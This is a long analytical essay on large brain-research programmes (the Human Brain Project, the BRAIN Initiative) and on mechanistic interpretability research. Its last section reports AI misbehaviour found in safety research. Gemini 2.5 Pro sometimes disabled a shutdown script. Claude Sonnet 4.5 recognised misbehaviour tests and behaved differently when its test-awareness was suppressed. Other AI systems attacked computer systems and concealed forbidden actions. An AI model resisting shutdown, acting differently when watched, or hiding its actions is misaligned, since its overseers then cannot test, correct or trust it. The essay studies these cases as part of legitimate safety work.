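The project's brain atlas is probably its most solid scientific product. Researchers sliced and imaged the brains of people who had died, mapped about 200 regions in three dimensions, and recorded how the boundaries vary from person to person. They identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. The atlas does not explain how the brain works, but it is useful to other scientists, who can look up which genes are active in a region or use the maps to interpret a patient's scan. In one study of depression, researchers used the maps to compare 73 patients with 73 healthy people and located tissue loss in a specific part of the frontal lobe.

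The project also turned two existing designs for brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers could use. Its modellers built a map of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in one part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

The work closest to helping patients was on epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons can remove the tissue where seizures start, but around 40% of patients who have this surgery still have seizures afterwards, often because the surgeons could not locate the source precisely. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help locate it. They divide a patient's brain into regions, represent the average activity of each region with a few equations, and connect the regions according to the patient's scans. They then adjust the model until its seizures resemble those that electrodes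 recorded in the patient, and identify the regions where the simulated seizures start.

An earlier test on past patients suggested that the model may have been finding seizure sources that surgeons had missed. Among patients who still had seizures after surgery, about 41% of the regions the model identified as sources lay outside the tissue surgeons had removed, according to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*. The share was much smaller among patients whose seizures had stopped. However, the test was small, and the doctors had not used the model to plan the operations.

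EPINOV, a randomised trial that began in 2019, should give a better answer. It was designed for 356 patients in French hospitals, and surgeons see the model's results for only one of the two groups. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase was due to finish in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The trial has therefore not yet shown whether the model improves surgery. In December 2025 the researchers presented two cases, and in one the model suggested that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures. Even if the trial succeeds, the company developing a commercial version will have to test it separately before hospitals can use it.

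Jirsa said he could not have done this work without the project's infrastructure. But the model simulates whole brain regions, not individual cells, so it draws little on Markram's original method. Pipa and colleagues call personalised modelling of this kind an "unforeseen" advance. They also note that most researchers still lack the computing power to simulate large models cell by cell.

Markram's Blue Brain Project continued separately with money from the Swiss government until it closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes a mission that had become creating software to semi-automatically build models of mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains. The mouse models represent an average animal, with simpler versions of the less familiar regions. The project counts around 300 papers and more than 18 million lines of code, which a non-profit foundation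 now helps other scientists use. This large body of work still falls far short of a simulated human brain.

### EBRAINS and the official verdict

From 2019 the Human Brain Project gathered its atlas, data, models and computing services into a single platform called EBRAINS. When the project ended, the platform had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions, and it later passed 10,000 users. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, called it a valuable tool and said that similar platforms lacked its scale. But researchers made little use of one part, the Medical Informatics Platform, an ambitious system for analysing patient records from hospitals across Europe without moving the records. This was partly because privacy rules made it hard to set up. Two later systems with narrower aims seem to have worked better.

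In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. After negotiations it reopened the call, and in January 2024 it awarded the full amount for a project lasting until the end of 2026. A shared tool needs funding for as long as people rely on it, and users can't plan far ahead if the platform has to find a new grant every three years. Long-term support for EBRAINS would have been a more natural use of flagship funding than a simulation with a ten-year deadline.

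Pipa and colleagues judged the project very favourably overall, crediting it with a "new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and a transformative effect on several fields, and citing more than 3,000 publications. Yves Frégnac, who stayed in the project after his 2014 article, was much less impressed: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work.

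The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. The official assessors also found fragmentation and acknowledged that nobody yet fully understands the human brain. But they mostly judged the project as a builder of infrastructure, and it did reasonably well at that after a bad start. Frégnac judged it by its promise to explain the brain, which it failed to keep.

The favourable assessment is weakened by the lack of any real comparison with other ways of spending the money. The project exceeded nine of its fifteen official performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. These figures show that people want the tools, but do not measure whether they learn more about the brain by using them. The open letter had proposed European Research Council grants as an alternative. The EU's €406 million would have paid for about 160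 of the Council's grants to senior scientists, at the usual maximum of €2.5 million each. Those grants might not have produced an atlas on this scale, which needs coordination, but they would probably have produced more of the experiments the critics thought were missing.

### Would a modest goal have won the money?

Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have got its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Ebell's account of the meetings supports this view. He said someone would ask for a more exciting version of the proposal, and then everyone, including the scientists, would begin repeating the stronger claims. The competition was for showcase projects, and the officials had to justify an enormous budget.

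The other finalists make the claim look too strong, because an extravagant goal was neither necessary nor sufficient to win, even in a contest that rewarded ambition. The graphene project won the same prize with a narrower engineering mission, to turn a known material into commercial products. It also spread decisions among many groups and avoided a comparable revolt. FuturICT, which proposed to simulate the world's societies and economies, lost. In the United States, the BRAIN Initiative won public money at about the same time to develop research tools, although politicians also presented it in grand terms.

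Graphene is an imperfect comparison because its path to industry was much clearer than that of brain research, so O'Leary could still be right that a European brain project needed an extravagant goal to get a billion euros. But it did not need one to get started, since the EU had already funded several collaborations between neuroscientists and computer engineers, with up to €12 million each over four years, and both SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS began outside the flagship. Markram's promise may have made the project larger, though its funding still fell almost €400 million short of the billion.

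## The US BRAIN Initiative: modest goals and an unstable budget

President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, six months before Europe's Human Brain Project began. Neuroscientists planned the American programme before most of the money arrived and built it around research tools. Scientists have not revolted against it, and it has reached several of its technical goals, but its budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025.

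### A plan from the people who would use it

The original idea was ambitious. In 2012 a group of scientists proposed recording every impulse of every neuron in a circuit, and later in whole brains. In February 2013, Obama praised the economic return on the Human Genome Project in a speech to Congress, then said that scientists were mapping the human brain "to unlock the answers to Alzheimer's".

NIH asked fifteen researchers, led by Cori Bargmann and William Newsome, to turn this ambition into a plan. They held four workshops in the summer of 2013, published a preliminary version that September and took public comments before finishing NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014). The plan reflects the view of Bargmann and another group member, Eve Marder, that a wiring diagram is not enough to understand a circuit. Researchers would have to identify the circuit's cells and connections, record its activity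 during behaviour, change that activity to test its effects, and work out the algorithms behind it.

The group chose seven priority areas. The first four were mostly about tools: a census of cell types, maps of connections, better recordings of neural activity, and ways to switch neurons on and off. The fifth was theory and data analysis, and the sixth was research on the human brain. The seventh was to combine the other six to explain how brain activity produces thought, emotion and action.

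The planners proposed ten years of work from fiscal 2016, emphasising technology for about the first five years and discoveries for the next five. They listed deliverables for the seven areas, with timelines and costs. Annual spending would rise to $400 million by 2020 and then run at $500 million until 2025. Including the first small grants in 2014 and 2015, the programme would last twelve years and cost about $4.5 billion. The planners acknowledged that they had not done a detailed cost analysis. They also expected parts of the plan to be obsolete within several years, so they asked for a board of scientists to update it.

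The plan was only partly modest. The group wrote that the initiative's most important outcome would be "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", which is about as ambitious as anything in Markram's grant proposal. But the tools would be useful even if that understanding never came, and the planners expected new treatments only "in the longer term".

### Competitive grants and the 2019 review

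NIH awards most of the money through grant competitions. NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that outside scientists review each application for merit, and NIH staff then choose among those with good scores according to the agency's priorities. Some of the planners later won grants, but they had to compete for them, which largely avoided the Human Brain Project's conflict of interest. Because the money is spread over many teams, one bad idea can fail without discrediting the whole programme. But separate teams may not produce data that fit together, so NIH also funded a few coordinated networks.

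Halfway through the plan, NIH convened a second group of scientists, led by Catherine Dulac and John Maunsell. In June 2019 the group reported that the initiative was making good progress. It kept the seven areas but revised the goals within them. It also recommended larger projects, including a cell atlas of the human brain, a connectome of the whole mouse brain, and tools for delivering genes or drugs to particular cell types. NIH has since started programmes for all three.

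The 2019 review was a planned correction, made while the programme was doing well. The Human Brain Project revised its goals only after a public scandal, when its leaders had much less freedom to choose what to keep. But the BRAIN Initiative's medical promise had become more prominent since the 2014 plan. The title of that plan included "A Scientific Vision", while the title of the 2019 review ended with "Toward Cures".

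### Counting the brain's cells

The census of cell types is the best example of a goal that outsiders can check. The planners wanted it early because laboratories need an agreed list of cell types before they can compare results, and because it is hard to record or control a type of neuron that nobody has defined. They admitted that scientists did not agree on what a type was, so they planned to start with large, well-known classes, divide them more finely as evidence came in, and accept an incomplete first version.

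To make such an atlas, researchers separate the cells in a piece of brain, measure which genes are active in each one, and use software to group cells with similar patterns. They then find where each group sits in intact slices of tissue. In 2014 NIH funded ten pilot projects to test different methods. In 2017 it set up a larger network, which published an atlas of one region, the primary motor cortex, in 2021 and an atlas of the whole mouse brain in December 2023. The main mouse study sorted about four million cells into 34 classes and, at the finest level, 5,322 clusters.

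The number of cell types in an atlas is a poor measure of progress, because software can always divide the cells into more groups. Better measures are how much of the brain the atlas covers, whether other laboratories find the same groups by other methods, and whether the groups also exist in related species.

The network's successor published an atlas of the basal ganglia on 12 November 2026. These structures deep in the brain help control movement, learning and decisions, and are involved in Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases. 科学网's *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关* (2026) reports that the atlas contains 21 million cells from six people, 3 million from three macaques and 1.5 million from two marmosets. Researchers identified 61 cell types that all three species share, which is good evidence that the types are real. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026)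 reports that the project has a standard naming system, so other laboratories can use the same labels. According to the Allen Institute's *mapping the basal ganglia*, all the data are openly available.

The census is still far from finished. In a related study, researchers examined nearly 4 million cells from 178 people aged 27 to over 90. The mix of cells differed from person to person, and the share of some types fell with age. An atlas based on six people can't capture much of this variation. Michael Hawrylycz of the Allen Institute told reporters that the team's next set of papers would probably cover the whole human brain. This forecast has no date, but it will be obvious whether the team has fulfilled it.

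### Treatments and theory

The initiative's director, John Ngai, said the new atlas was already "paving the way toward targeted therapies" for Huntington's and Parkinson's diseases. Newsroom America's *NIH-Funded Scientists Map the Brain's Basal Ganglia in Unprecedented Detail* (2026), which carries the NIH announcement, describes one possible treatment tested in mice. Researchers used a genetic switch to raise levels of a dopamine precursor in particular cells, which eased symptoms of Parkinson's disease and reduced common side effects. Another team used the atlas to find cells deep in the brain that may be disrupted in people with autism, which standard methods would probably have missed. Both results are promising, but neither is close to being a treatment.

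The initiative has come closer to helping patients through implanted devices. Its grants supported work on adaptive deep brain stimulation, which adjusts electrical pulses to a patient's brain activity, and American regulators approved a version for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. However, this improved an existing treatment, since surgeons had been implanting simpler stimulators for decades. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026), by the president of the Dana Foundation, a private funder of brain research, describes a similar approach to post-traumatic stress disorder. In a pilot study, researchers identified brain activity linked to fear and traumatic memories and programmed implants to respond to it. The study was too small to show how well the method works in general.

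Twelve years is not long for medical research, since gene therapy took about thirty to reach its original goal. But the lack of a theory is a bigger failure by the planners' own standard. Their ten-year plan ended in fiscal 2025, and nobody has a mechanistic account of mental function. Even for the fly, whose wiring diagram is nearly complete, researchers can predict only some simple behaviours. The initiative also has no agreed test for this goal as clear as the one for the census. Researchers can check whether an atlas covers a brain region, but it is much harder to say what result would show that someone had explained thought. Frégnac and Laurent made the same objection to the plan to simulate a human brain.

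NIH may not lobby Congress, so other people have to make the case for its budget, and they tend to emphasise treatments. In March 2026, 150 organisations wrote to Congress asking for more money for the initiative. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* quotes Jennifer French, who chairs the board of the coalition that coordinated the letter, as saying that today's research "turns into treatments for tomorrow". Her claim is more defensible than Obama's line about Alzheimer's, partly because it names no disease or date, but that also makes it impossible to disprove.

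### A cliff written into law

Congress gives the initiative base funding each year through ten NIH institutes and centres. It also gives extra money under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set the initiative's share in advance for every year from 2017 to 2026. The amounts varied widely, as the following table shows. The figures up to 2025 come from NIH, and the 2026 figures come from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*.

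| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The entire fall in funding from 2023 to 2025 came from Cures Act money. Lawmakers had set those amounts in 2016, so the cuts can't have been a judgement on what the initiative achieved afterwards. The 33% rise in 2026 doesn't show renewed confidence either, because all but $4 million of it was also scheduled in 2016.

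The schedule explains only part of the fall in funding. When the Cures Act money jumped by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut the base by $238 million, and it did not restore the base when the extra money shrank. The 2025 budget was $299 million lower than the 2022 budget, mostly because of the missing base money. This was Congress's choice, and a programme with stronger political support might have avoided it. Lawmakers most likely used the temporary increase to free money for other things, since there is little sign that they were unhappy with the research.

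The initiative's planners asked for $500 million a year from 2021 to 2025, and it received an average of about $517 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. But the money arrived unevenly. NIH usually commits to a grant for several years, so when the budget drops, it has to keep paying for old projects and has much less for new ones. Takashi Kozai, a bioengineer at the University of Pittsburgh, worried that researchers who had just finished their training would not be able to start laboratories, and that the field would lose their skills.

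The drop surprised many scientists, although the funding schedule was public. The 2024 budget became law almost halfway through the fiscal year, and Ngai told researchers in April that NIH would keep supporting current grants "albeit with some adjustments". Doris Tsao, a Berkeley neuroscientist whose research the initiative partly funds, learned of the cut from social media and said she was "shocked", according to The Transmitter's *$278 million cut in BRAIN Initiative funding leaves neuroscientists in limbo*.

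Since 2025 researchers have also had trouble getting the money that Congress does approve. NIH now pays for more grants upfront instead of year by year, so its budget covers fewer projects. This contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, told Congress in April 2026 that halfway through the fiscal year NIH had committed only about 15% of its budget for outside research. On 31 August the initiative announced a new programme for teams of three to six investigators and gave them 38 days to apply. "A month is crazy," one former grant recipient said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). These problems affect much of NIH, so they are not evidence about the initiative's reputation either.

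### The 2027 budget

The Cures Act money ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September. If Congress leaves the base at $234 million, the initiative will have 45% less than in 2026 and about a third of what it had in 2023. The 150 organisations asked for $468 million, the same as the base in 2022, to close the gap.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. The White House wanted to cut the whole NIH budget by more than 10%, but in June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would raise it by 0.2%, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats confirms that the bill contains no Cures Act money. The bill would give $62 million more to the neurology institute that co-leads the initiative, but the institute's total does not show how much of the missing $195 million it would replace. In November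 the Senate committee proposed $500 million more for NIH as a whole, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, generally at 2026 rates.

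## Mechanistic interpretability: from full reverse-engineering to tested usefulness

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every neuron, read the strength of every connection and change any of them, which the BRAIN Initiative's planners could only hope for. But they still can't explain how a large language model arrives at most of its answers. Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to explain networks completely. Since 2025 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to narrower problems, where they can check whether looking inside a model helps.

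### Features, circuits and an "MRI for AI"

The original programme came from OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that recognises objects in photographs and made three claims about such networks. The first is that their basic units are features, which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second is that features join into circuits, whose connections carry out a procedure that people can follow, such as detecting a car by combining wheels and windows. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

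Their best evidence came from a group of neurons that detect curves. They worked out from the connections how these neurons did it, then tested the explanation by building a replacement with every connection set by hand, a kind of test neuroscientists can't yet run on a fly. The replacement behaved much like the original.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and described the main obstacle. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the strength of their connection could reflect any of 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network stored more features than it had neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons, which they called superposition.

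The promises grew after Olah and others left to found Anthropic. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, along with its other weaknesses. Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

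Anthropic had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and traced some circuits in language models. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature becomes active before the model arrives at Austin. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total. He also expected there were millions of circuits, and researchers had found only a few, by hand. He acknowledged a gap between the theory and its practical value.

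Amodei's goal was 2027, but his forecast was 2030 to 2035. Readers could easily miss the distinction, and the essay was also meant for people outside research. Amodei wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability time to mature. He also expected "brain scans" of models to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable ones. With these plans, the promise was turning into what Van Lente calls a requirement.

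### How a sparse autoencoder works

The 30 million features came from a tool called the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to try to undo superposition.

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with a small Google model whose lists contain 2,304 numbers each. They used the activations from 500 million words and word fragments to train a second, much simpler network with two halves. The encoder turns each list, x, into 73,728 feature strengths, z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, d, which is also a list of 2,304 numbers. Apart from a constant, it rebuilds the original by adding up the directions of the active features:

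x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes the use of features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Many newer versions control the number of active features more directly. Korznikov and colleagues tried targets from 80 to 320 active features.

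Without pressure to keep few directions active, 73,728 directions could reproduce any list of 2,304 numbers in infinitely many ways, with no reason to prefer one. Researchers assume that any passage involves only a few of the model's concepts, so they hope that the reconstruction with the fewest active directions will match those concepts. To label a feature, they look at the passages that activate it most, or ask another AI model to do so. One of Anthropic's labels was "genres of music that express discontent".

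Teams competed to build autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Accuracy was easy to measure, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so nobody could tell whether a better score meant an autoencoder had found more of them.

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial data from 3,200 features they had defined themselves, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of real models. All four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider good. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%.

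The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. I estimate from the feature frequencies in the test that the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can score well while missing nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for safety, because a feature for planning to deceive someone would presumably be rare.

### Losing to a simpler method

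A month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders had failed a practical test. The task was to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning, which computes a weighted sum of the activations using weights fitted to labelled examples. The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few autoencoder features.

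The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do well on familiar data, since it had learned from the labels directly. But they thought the probe using the autoencoder's features would do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn coincidental patterns. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters.

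The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 means guessing. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

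Another of their results shows why reconstruction was a poor guide. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The information the autoencoder lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor is most needed.

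Smith and colleagues could not say why the autoencoders performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed some of the relevant ones. The autoencoders did prove useful in one way, for finding a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks revealed that all the questions in the data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation instead of harmful intent. They fixed the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

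One task can't settle whether a method is useful, but other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders, even at spotting flaws in a dataset. The study was not fully independent, since two of its five authors had also worked on DeepMind's. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the research, the team describes being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a strong enough baseline.

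Critics had asked for such comparisons earlier. *EIS XIII*, a May 2024 critique of Anthropic's work, argued that the company had not yet shown that autoencoders were more useful in practice than baselines. DeepMind's team now cut back its research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

Interpretability also has a problem with false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used an analysis that was standard at the time and made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

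The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Earlier studies had used autoencoders and circuit-finding methods to produce plausible explanations of random networks.

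Some of these results are true but misleading. A random network still passes on information about its input words, so a probe can learn which words signal a good review. This doesn't show that the network itself uses that information.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weakest false positives, much as a stricter threshold did for candidate genes. A deeper problem is that trained networks often have several ways of producing the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well. To choose between them, researchers need to intervene in the network in ways that would give different results under each explanation, since a larger sample doesn't help.

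*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and accepting only effects that exceed those found in the copy. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The shuffled version of Shiu's fly model was the same kind of control.

Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to autoencoders, training some with parts fixed at or near random values. These scored similarly to normal autoencoders on three common tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be labelled, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour.

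The comparison discredits the scores more than the autoencoders, because some of the controls were not fully random. One control that matched normal autoencoders on labelling let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A direction that began unrelated to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

### DeepMind changes its measure of success

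On 1 December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, and would judge their progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. For example, if the goal is to find out what a future model is hiding, researchers can train a present-day model to keep a secret and see whether their methods extract it.

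Their reason was their own experience of spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more from proxy tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

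The team also changed how it works. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once before they should move on. They also try the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning, which seemed to show confusion about whether finishing the task took priority. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

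Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss any model that lies without writing them. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy might differ from the real goal.

This was a real recalibration because the team changed its measure, methods and rules for when to stop. Unlike the Human Brain Project's recalibration, it came from insiders, who published their own negative results. The new strategy did not by itself solve the problem of random networks, but a method that must beat a baseline on a practical task can't succeed just by producing plausible labels.

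### The model that recognised its tests

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of the time, it also said that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

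Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers recorded the model's activations for the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction that roughly represented fictionality, which they suppressed while the model worked through the scenarios. They made three more directions from other pairs of prompts and took several from autoencoder features related to testing or fakery.

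Suppressing any of these directions made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the most effective ones, the model misbehaved in 8–9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disrupting the model.

Nanda and colleagues went further than the evidence when they concluded that the tests had measured awareness of being tested rather than alignment. The 8–9% was the highest rate of misbehaviour for any direction, and most directions gave 1–5% or none. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect, as it did in candidate-gene studies. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any interference. In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate from zero to only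 a few per cent, and in those about financial crime the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was also "genuinely fairly aligned".

Anthropic also could not rule out that the directions contained something besides awareness of testing, such as a tendency to behave ethically. The result was still useful because Anthropic had a specific reason to distrust an important safety test, and looking inside the model gave it a rough idea of how much the problem mattered.

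The example is weaker evidence about which methods work best. Nanda stressed that subtracting activations for a pair of prompts was enough, and said the field's ambitious work had been useless here. But in further tests, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic had also found that this feature became more active in the tempting scenarios during training. That fits Nanda's own view that autoencoders are good for discovery.

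### The case for full understanding

Several researchers think the field should remain ambitious. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) points out that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He adds that neural network research was once mocked and marginal too. But he admits that he can't yet point to a clear case in which interpretability has made AI safer. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour for now, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

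In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the ambitious programme can succeed only if people can understand the procedures networks learn when they generalise to new situations. They call this conjecture Explanatory Optimism. DeepMind's team suspects that it is only partly true. They think networks contain some clear structure that drives most important behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If they are right, researchers could explain a good deal about a model and still be unable to rule out a rare, dangerous behaviour.

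Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change. He argued that asking how each project will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem, though he considered DeepMind's approach more principled than most of the work he was criticizing.

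Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue with it. But they claim that too many interpretability researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, though they admit this is hard to measure. Ngo's historical examples are selective, because we remember the curious people who succeeded. But his objection is a strong one against a two-week limit, which would probably have ended the work on curve detectors long before it reached the thousands of hours its authors report.

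Other critics say that proxy tasks reward changing a model's behaviour over understanding it. A method can improve a score without teaching anyone how the model works, and a real discovery may not beat a simple baseline on any practical task. If only the score decides which projects continue, research aimed at understanding will lose out. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding too. Researchers can use an explanation to predict what will happen when they change part of a network, then check the prediction. This answers the objection in principle, as long as teams choose such tasks rather than the ones that are easiest to score.

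Ambitious work still attracts money. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks may be much easier to understand than most researchers think. The following month, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

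### Interpretability at the end of 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field in November and asked whether understanding models makes them safer. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious programmes, it found researchers studying how models change during training, tracing behaviour back to training data, asking models to explain themselves, and using AI to automate the work. The survey says it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. It also warns that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims.

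One of the newer methods translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

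Like older autoencoders, these systems learn by reconstructing activations, so a good reconstruction score alone should not convince anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies with independent methods. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool did better than the baselines. However, a language model that nobody fully understands writes the descriptions, and it could describe thoughts that are not there.

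Some researchers have even returned to studying single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without any extra training. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found roughly the same with autoencoders, but this time the researchers included the comparison from the start.

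Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on understanding networks fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

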